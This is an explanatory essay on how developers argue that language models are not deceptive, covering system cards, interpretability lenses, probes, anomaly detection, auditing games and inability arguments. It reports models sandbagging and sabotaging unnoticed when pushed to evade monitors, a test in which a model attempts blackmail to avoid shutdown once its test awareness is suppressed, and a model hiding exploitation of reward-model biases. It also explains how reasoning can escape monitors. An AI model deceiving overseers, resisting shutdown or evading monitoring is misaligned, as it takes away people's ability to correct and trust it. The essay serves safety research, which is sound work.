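Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, spent a few days testing early versions of Opus 4.6. It found no flagrant misalignment, but the model often remarked that it was being tested, so Apollo declined to give a formal assessment. It said in the card that the testing "should not provide evidence for or against the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6". In terms of the law of likelihood, Apollo judged that it would have seen much the same results whether or not the model was aligned. Apollo tested behaviour, but the same reasoning applies to a detector that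 runs on the same prompts.

### What the verdicts rest on

None of the three cards bases its overall verdict on the absence of a feature. Based on the "preponderance of the evidence", most of it from tests of behaviour, Anthropic called Sonnet 4.5 very likely one of the most trustworthy systems released so far. It judged the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Opus 4.6 low after automated audits, trial use by staff and customers, a review of training data, tests by outside organisations and work on the model's internals.

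The internal checks matter more as support for the other tests. Anthropic gave its use of interpretability tools as one of three reasons for not believing that Opus 4.6's awareness of being tested had hidden important problems. The other two were better tests and observations of real use. If the tools missed something, the behavioural results would also be weaker evidence than they appear.

Anthropic's risk reports make a longer argument about sabotage, with a similar structure. *Summary and Comments on Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk* lists the three general claims of the 2025 report on Claude Opus 4: that the model was unreliable at long and complex tasks, that it could not reliably hide its reasoning on them even when told to, and that it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report and did not list model internals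 separately in its summary of the types of evidence.

METR's review of the 2026 report on Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026) quotes a claim that combines simulated scenarios, interpretability, monitoring of real use and external testing into a single negative finding. Another Anthropic risk report lists "exploratory interpretability investigations" in its contents, alongside exercises with model organisms and checks on whether the model's written reasoning is faithful.

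In its summary of the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic stated that it did not believe the model had dangerous coherent goals, or that the model was good enough at deception to invalidate the evidence. The second statement supports the first, because a negative finding is useful evidence only if a deceptive model would have had trouble producing it. The 2025 report relied in the same way on the claim that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning. But this support gets weaker as models improve. In the system card, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 was significantly better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks unnoticed when told to, though it did not think the improvement was large enough to undermine its other conclusions.

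Several negative findings lower suspicion more if the checks miss deceptive models independently. Suppose a developer thinks a model has a 10 per cent chance of being deceptive and runs three checks, each of which misses half of all deceptive models and passes every honest one. If the misses are independent, an eighth of deceptive models pass all three checks, and passing them lowers the chance of deception to about 1.4 per cent. If the checks all miss the same half, perhaps because those models recognise every test, the chance falls only to about 5.3 per cent, the same as after a single check.

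The checks on Claude models could fail together for several reasons. Earlier Claude models graded transcripts, monitored staff use and filtered the transcripts that features had flagged. Evaluators from the same family may agree because they share assumptions, which is one of three concerns raised in *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of a later card. The others are that monitoring written reasoning misses whatever the model doesn't write down, and that Anthropic underestimates the model's awareness of being tested. The critique claims that some verdicts are more confident than the methods justify, but it does not claim that the model is unsafe.

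### Whether the list is complete

These cards do not support premise 5, that the list of behaviours is complete, and Anthropic does not claim that it is. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic sorted problems from real conversations into seven types, including invented facts, hostility towards the user and false claims to have finished a task, and described the list as "not exhaustive". Users had rated these conversations, or automatic classifiers had flagged them as harmful. A user who believes a false report has no reason to flag it, so a list built this way is likely to leave out successful deception in particular.

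The tests also leave out whole settings. Anthropic noted that its alignment tests of Sonnet 4.5 included no images and no conversations in languages other than English. When the UK AI Security Institute tested Opus 4.6, it looked only for sabotage of AI safety research, and only in a limited number of scenarios. It added that a model might sabotage research very rarely, or wait until it was confident of not being caught.

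A longer list of features helps somewhat, because specific features may catch misbehaviour that a general deception feature misses. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods Anthropic used on its later model Claude Mythos Preview, gives examples as specific as "avoiding suspicion", "security bypass" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". But even a hundred such features cover only what someone thought to look for or happened to notice.

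Comparing a model with its earlier versions avoids some of this difficulty, because researchers don't have to name the behaviour first. In Opus 4.6, the comparison showed that a feature for spiritual and metaphysical content had become much more active across many tests, a change that researchers probably wouldn't have listed as a danger in advance. But researchers inspect only the features that changed most, and they must know what a feature represents before they can judge whether it is concerning. They could find a variable like Smith's step counter, which matches nothing in the text, near the top of the ranking and still be unable to interpret it.

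## Safety arguments that do not need a single mechanism

A developer who cannot defend premise 2, the assumption that all deception depends on one mechanism, can try five other arguments. Each relies on a different premise instead, and some support only a narrower conclusion.

### Plans that have to be readable

Acts of deception with different causes may still depend on the same process. Suppose a coding model tries to sabotage a project over several days without its supervisor noticing. It has to keep track of what she has seen, choose when to act and keep its reports consistent. If it can do this only by writing out its reasoning, a monitor that reads the reasoning can catch the plan, whatever led the model to adopt it. This argument replaces premise 2 with the assumption that any plan complex enough to cause serious harm must pass through a process that people can read. That assumption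 rests on the difficulty of the task, so deceptive acts need not have anything else in common.

*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) defines scheming as covertly and strategically pursuing goals that the developers did not intend, and distinguishes three ways a model might reason about it. Visible reasoning appears in the model's output, where a person or another model can easily detect it. Obfuscated reasoning is also in the output but disguised, for example in a code. Hidden reasoning produces nothing a monitor can see, perhaps because it takes place entirely in the activations. Finding no harmful plans in a model's written reasoning is good evidence of safety only if the model cannot plan the harm in an obfuscated or hidden way.

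Reasoning in the activations may have a readable bottleneck of its own. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for one in several Claude models. They built a "Jacobian lens", which lists the words that a model's activations dispose it to write, now or later. For each layer, they measured how a small change in the activations h would change the final layer's activations at the same token and every later one, and averaged over a thousand prompts:

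J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h.

Multiplying the activations by J and applying the model's usual output step gives a score for every word. The averaging mostly removes effects that occur in only one context. An effect of 6 in one prompt out of a thousand averages out to 0.006, while an effect of 2 in every prompt averages out to 2.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens lists "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. Over 50 such questions, the swap produced the answer for the swapped-in concept 54 per cent of the time in the smallest model and 70 per cent in the two larger ones.

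To test whether the unspoken step also affected the answer by another route, they built an ordinary probe direction for it and split it into a part made of the lens's word directions and a remainder. The word part accounted for only 10 to 15 per cent of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61 per cent of trials, compared with 28 per cent for the remainder. When they held the word part fixed, swapping the remainder changed the answer in only 6 per cent. For these questions, most of the effect they could produce passed through directions that people can read as words.

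Some of the lens's readings are also directly relevant to scheming. In a test that gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 the means to blackmail an executive who is about to shut it down, the lens listed "leverage" and "threat" before the model had written anything. It also listed "fake" and "fictional". Suppressing the directions for such words cut the share of replies in which the model said it was being tested from 71 to 3 per cent, and attempts at blackmail rose from none to 13 in 180 replies. Recognising the test was evidently one reason the model behaved well, and the directions the lens could read represented that recognition.

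But many tasks bypass them. In one experiment, researchers swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while the model read a Spanish passage. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to. In another experiment, the model broke lines of text at about the right length although no number appeared in the lens. When asked how long the line was, it gave the figure, and numbers did appear. A monitor searching the lens for the line length would therefore have found nothing while the model was using that length to break lines.

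Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that all misaligned reasoning passes through these directions, and they accept that a sufficiently practised misbehaviour might not. A habit needs no plan, so the model that gives Alice wrong dates by trained reflex could do so without a readable step, as could a model whose deception is tacit. The argument is better suited to sabotage that has to adapt to an unfamiliar situation.

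The readings can be ambiguous too. While Claude Opus 4.5 was reading the fabricated news about its developer's interpretability team, the lens listed "fake" and "fraud", which described the search results. A monitor that counted such words would have to distinguish deception by the model from deception in the text it was reading. The lens also covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers.

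### How much a model can plan without writing

The more a model can work out before writing, the less it has to write down. Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing any working, and the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 rising to the top in that order through the layers. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the most active word directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, its scores on school maths problems fell much less if it wrote out its working. Writing apparently let it record what it would otherwise have held in those directions. So a model might be able to keep a three-step plan off the page but might have to write down one with thirty steps, and the limit will differ between models.

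OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its model GPT-6 Astra suggests that written reasoning is becoming less informative. The model has more control over what it writes in its reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When researchers pushed it to evade their monitors, it could sandbag undetected and sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed. According to Gizmodo, the model's safety card describes a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use its reasoning. A 2025 paper co-written by OpenAI researchers had called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile".

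These results come mostly from tests in which the researchers told the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI found the model less likely than its predecessor to violate safety restrictions overall. OpenAI also saw no sign of the model hiding reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and concluded that evasion may be mostly limited to tasks that need less reasoning. That fits the argument, since harder plans would still have to appear in the visible reasoning. But sandbagging takes little planning, and it can spoil the tests that developers use to reach their other conclusions.

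Design changes could move the limit further. Astra uses a looped transformer, which passes activations through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before it writes a token. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were less alarmed by the effect on Astra than by the precedent, because they feared other companies would extend the technique until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all. A developer who relies on readable plans therefore has to measure what each new model can do without writing.

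### Claims about named threats

A developer can also make a claim about one specific threat instead of trying to rule out deception in general. For example, the claim could be that a model does not falsely report having run tests in coding sessions. This argument only needs the premise that this behaviour, in this setting, sets off the detector. The developer can check that premise because the system's log shows which tests ran. The developer can use the log to correctly label thousands of reports for training a probe, and thousands more for measuring its sensitivity.

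Simple tools seem to suit the job of detecting a known concept. Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. Nanda (2025) explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that these did well when researchers did not know what was going on inside a model and wanted hypotheses, but that probes and steering did better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change. Natarajan and colleagues also found that matching a probe to a type of deception improved detection, although choosing the best of many probes inflated the gain.

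*No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that researchers who build a probe without understanding the model save effort at first but have to make it up when they validate the probe. The post endorses probes for detecting jailbreaks, where researchers can check the probe's results against the text. They can't check for internal deception this way, so validating a probe for it will take advances in either mechanistic understanding or behavioural testing.

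Narrow claims are therefore best supported where a probe is least needed. If the log is available for every session, comparing it with the model's report will catch false claims more reliably than any probe. A probe is more useful if developers can consult the log during validation but not in deployment, or if checking it every time would take too long. They must then show that the validated sessions resemble those where the log goes unchecked.

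Covering many threats this way also increases false alarms. If a developer runs 20 independent detectors and each wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest conversations, together they will wrongly flag about 18 per cent (1 − 0.99²⁰). To bring the total back to 1 per cent, each detector could flag only about 0.05 per cent, and the stricter thresholds would miss more real cases. Clean results from all 20 would also not rule out a threat that none of them covers, such as a model that never lies about running tests but deletes the ones that fail.

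### Unusual reasons

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reviews methods for detecting backdoors, reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) and censorship. Nearly all of them require the developer to know which behaviour to look for, and usually to supply labelled examples. Anomaly detection is meant to avoid this by looking for any departure from how a model normally works.

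*Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (Paul Christiano, 2022) describes research by the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows. In ARC's example, cameras watch a diamond in a vault, and a model predicts very accurately what they will show. Sometimes the model predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there, and sometimes it predicts a picture that looks the same because a thief will tamper with the cameras.

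Christiano proposed starting with cases where nobody has tampered with anything and finding the normal reason the model predicts a diamond. On a new input, researchers would test whether that reason still explains the prediction, and flag the case if it doesn't. They wouldn't need to know about thieves or understand the reason themselves. This approach replaces premise 2 with the assumption that whenever the model does something harmful, its internal reasons differ detectably from those behind its behaviour in trusted cases.

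A simple detector measures how far a new case's activations lie from the trusted ones, allowing for how much each activation normally varies. Suppose two independent activations both average 0 in trusted cases, with standard deviations of 10 and 1. The distance for a case with activations (a, b) is

√((a/10)² + (b/1)²).

A case at (10, 0) has a distance of 1, which is ordinary, while one at (0, 5) has a distance of 5 and stands out, although its activations have moved only half as far. But the distance does not show why the case stands out. An honest answer to a new kind of question might also be at (0, 5), and a useful model has to answer new kinds of questions all the time.

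The opposite error, missing a real betrayal, is more serious. A model might behave well in training only to get deployed, then turn on its developers once it can, with the same aim throughout. If "the normal reason" includes that aim, the betrayal has the same reason as the good behaviour, and a detector that compares reasons would miss it. The trusted cases therefore have to be ones where the model did the right thing for the right reason, and good behaviour alone doesn't establish that.

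In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested the idea on models with two ways of answering. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 "Alice-like" names and to use a faulty rule when it contained one of 16 "Bob-like" names. The detectors learned normal behaviour from easy questions with Alice-like names, then had to pick out the Bob-like cases among hard questions with unseen names. The table gives the average AUC for four of the tasks.

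| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.528 |

The detectors worked well on arithmetic but unevenly on other tasks. Some of their failures on Llama mean little, because the model had not learned the faulty rule. But it had learned the rule on the two non-arithmetic tasks in the table, and the detectors still averaged close to chance. Johnston and colleagues concluded that the methods may be useful when little is at stake, but need improvement before anyone relies on them when the stakes are higher.

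In some cases, Bob's faulty rule happened to give the right answer. In Mistral, a detector based on distance had an AUC of 0.828 on these cases and 0.790 on the others. Christiano wanted exactly this ability to separate cases that have the same output for different reasons. However, every anomalous case also had a Bob-like name, so the detector may have been responding to how the model classifies names. An earlier version of the test used only the names Alice and Bob, and adding more names made detection harder in most tasks, which suggests that some cases had been detected by their names.

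In newer work, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) also aims to tell whether a model is "reasoning normally", using backdoors as its test case. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* compares the suspect model with a clean reference model on ordinary text and looks for remaining differences. It works without a description of the fault but requires a reference model known to be free of it. If both models learned the same fault from the same data, the comparison would not reveal it.

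### Audits for a fault nobody has described

Developers can validate the people and procedures that search for faults instead of validating a detector. Researchers plant a fault in a model and ask auditors to find it without telling them what it is. The auditors may use any method, so the argument requires no assumptions about mechanisms. It does require that auditors who find the planted faults would also find a natural one.

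Marks and colleagues built such a test in 2025. As Gurnee and colleagues describe it, the model believed that the reward models that scored its replies in training had a fixed set of biases, such as favouring recipes that contain chocolate. It learned to exploit these biases and to hide this from users. Teams then tried to discover the model's objective, with access either to its internals or only to its inputs and outputs. In the exercise Amodei described, more than one team succeeded. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) applies the format to models that hide their abilities.

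Gurnee and colleagues later tried the Jacobian lens on the same model. At the start of its replies, "reward" and "bias" kept appearing among the 25 highest-scoring words, even when the user had asked for a banana bread recipe or the product of 17 and 23. Neither word appeared for a version of the model without the hidden objective. This might well have been a useful clue for an auditor, but the researchers already knew which two words to count. An auditor who didn't would have had to pick them out from a list dominated by words such as "assistant" and "prompt".

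They also examined a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. On 40 ordinary coding prompts, the lens listed words such as "fake" and "secretly" far more often than in a clean model. On prompts unrelated to coding, its output showed no sign of the fault, so an audit confined to general conversation would have missed it. Much of the signal was present after the model had read invented documents about cheating but before it had practised cheating, so the words may partly reflect what it had read.

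Planted faults may not resemble natural ones. When researchers plant a fault by training a model on texts about it, they also teach the model the vocabulary for it. The model might have no such vocabulary for a tendency that emerged because it happened to earn rewards. Researchers could easily build ten models with ten different hidden objectives, all planted the same way and all detectable for the same reason.

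The formula behind the rule of three also applies to audits. If auditors find all n planted faults, and each was drawn independently at random from the faults that training can produce, the 95% upper confidence bound m on the share of such faults they would miss satisfies (1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05.

| Faults planted, all found | Share that auditors might still miss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 10 | 26% |
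| 59 | 5% |

Ten faults planted by the same method may provide little more evidence than one. Nobody knows how to randomly sample natural faults, so even 59 successes on planted faults would need a separate argument that those faults are representative of natural ones.

An audit can also fail because the fault rarely shows. Balesni and colleagues describe a scheming model that acts on only one in 10,000 good opportunities. In 3,000 realistic tests, it would have about a 26 per cent chance of acting at least once. Over a million real opportunities, it would act about 100 times. Auditors who can examine the model's internals have an advantage if the disposition leaves a trace there even when the model does not act on it, as the hidden objective did when the user asked for the product of 17 and 23.

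### Missing abilities

The remaining argument concerns what a model can do. If every way of causing a certain harm requires some ability, and the model lacks that ability, then it cannot cause the harm, whatever mechanisms it contains. Balesni and colleagues observed in 2024 that developers were relying mainly on arguments of this kind. They break down the risk from scheming as follows:

P(harm) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme | can) × P(harm | will scheme).

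A search for signs of deception addresses the second of the three probabilities that are multiplied to give the risk. Balesni and colleagues thought the science behind that term was too immature to be the main support for a safety case. Inability arguments lower one of the other two probabilities. If the three values are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2, the risk is 1 per cent. Showing that the chance the model can scheme is 0.05 rather than 0.5 would lower the risk to 0.1 per cent, even if the developer learned nothing about the model's aims.

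To make the argument, researchers map the abilities that lead to the harm, write tasks that test each one, run the tests and combine the results. The map must include every relevant ability and the tasks must cover the map, so this argument also has a completeness problem. The problem may be more manageable because many plans can depend on the same ability. For example, a model that cannot work out that its developers' goals oppose its own cannot scheme against them in any way that depends on knowing this.

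A model that cannot scheme may still commit sabotage. Balesni and colleagues point to models that researchers had fine-tuned to insert security holes under certain conditions. Such a model need not be able to devise the plan, because a person has already done so. Developers who argue from an inability to scheme must therefore also show that nobody has tampered with the training data, that the model could not do harm even after such tampering, or that safeguards would catch it.

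Tests can also fail to bring out an ability the model has. One remedy for sandbagging is to fine-tune the model on examples of excellent work so that it consistently performs at its best, but Balesni and colleagues explain that this can hide some abilities. A model might solve hard physics problems either by deriving the answer or by writing a simulation. If all the examples are derivations, fine-tuning will make the model less likely to write simulations, and the test will understate its ability if it was better at simulations.

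Another remedy is to monitor the model for an intention to sandbag, which again requires readable reasoning. Astra's ability to sandbag undetected under pressure therefore weakens both arguments. Inability arguments also stop holding as models improve. OpenAI reports that Astra, given the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop exploits for them without step-by-step guidance. This rules out arguing that it lacks the skills for serious cyberattacks.

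When a model has the ability, developers can argue instead that their safeguards would stop it. They assume that the model will try to cause harm, have a red team play the model's part, and strengthen the safeguards until the attacks fail. This argument doesn't need a detector of deception, but it needs a red team that is better than the model at defeating the safeguards. The team has some advantages, since it knows the security arrangements and can try again after a failure, whereas a model would probably get caught. Balesni and colleagues knew of no reliable way to show that these advantages are enough.

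### Layers that miss different cases

Each of these arguments leaves gaps, and Nanda, who calls interpretability "not a silver bullet", does not expect it to fill them alone. He hopes to use it alongside other methods. Elsewhere in 2025 he criticised the common view that developers must look inside a model because a clever one could fake its behaviour. He argued that people who hold this view judge black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, more strictly than interpretability, which has equally deep problems. He thought neither could protect very reliably against a system far more intelligent than people.

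Besides asking a model whether it is honest, researchers using black-box methods can edit its written reasoning so that the model seems to have concluded it is not being tested, or put the same questions to many copies that cannot coordinate and look for inconsistencies. One argument for interpretability is that companies train their models hard to sound friendly and honest. That training may affect outputs more than internals, making the outputs of commercial models less revealing than those of research models. If so, success with black-box methods on research models may overstate how well they will work on commercial ones.

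Nanda values interpretability partly as a source of evidence whose errors differ from those of other methods. This benefit shrinks when the methods miss the same cases. If two detectors each miss 20 per cent of deceptive acts and their misses are independent, 4 per cent of acts escape both. If the second detector catches only a quarter of what the first misses, 15 per cent escape both.

Detectors that look different can do well and badly on the same tasks. Johnston and colleagues compared several that read activations, including one that counts sparse autoencoder features never active in trusted cases. Across tasks and layers, these detectors' scores had correlations of 0.97 and 0.99 with those of a simple distance measure. The correlation was only 0.60 for a detector based on how much changing parts of the model would affect its answer. That detector sometimes did a little better than chance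 where the others failed, but simply combining the two kinds of evidence did not improve the results. These correlations don't show whether the detectors missed the same individual cases, so developers would need to count shared misses directly.

The model itself can also make the layers' failures overlap. If it recognises tests, it can behave well in an audit and underperform in a test of its abilities. If it can plan without writing the plan down, it can evade a monitor that reads its reasoning, and an inability argument may depend on that same monitor to check for sandbagging. Developers can estimate the overlap by running every layer on the same model organisms and counting the cases that get past all of them. That count covers only the kinds of deception they have managed to build, and the remaining risk is still at least as large as the risk from any mechanism that every layer misses.
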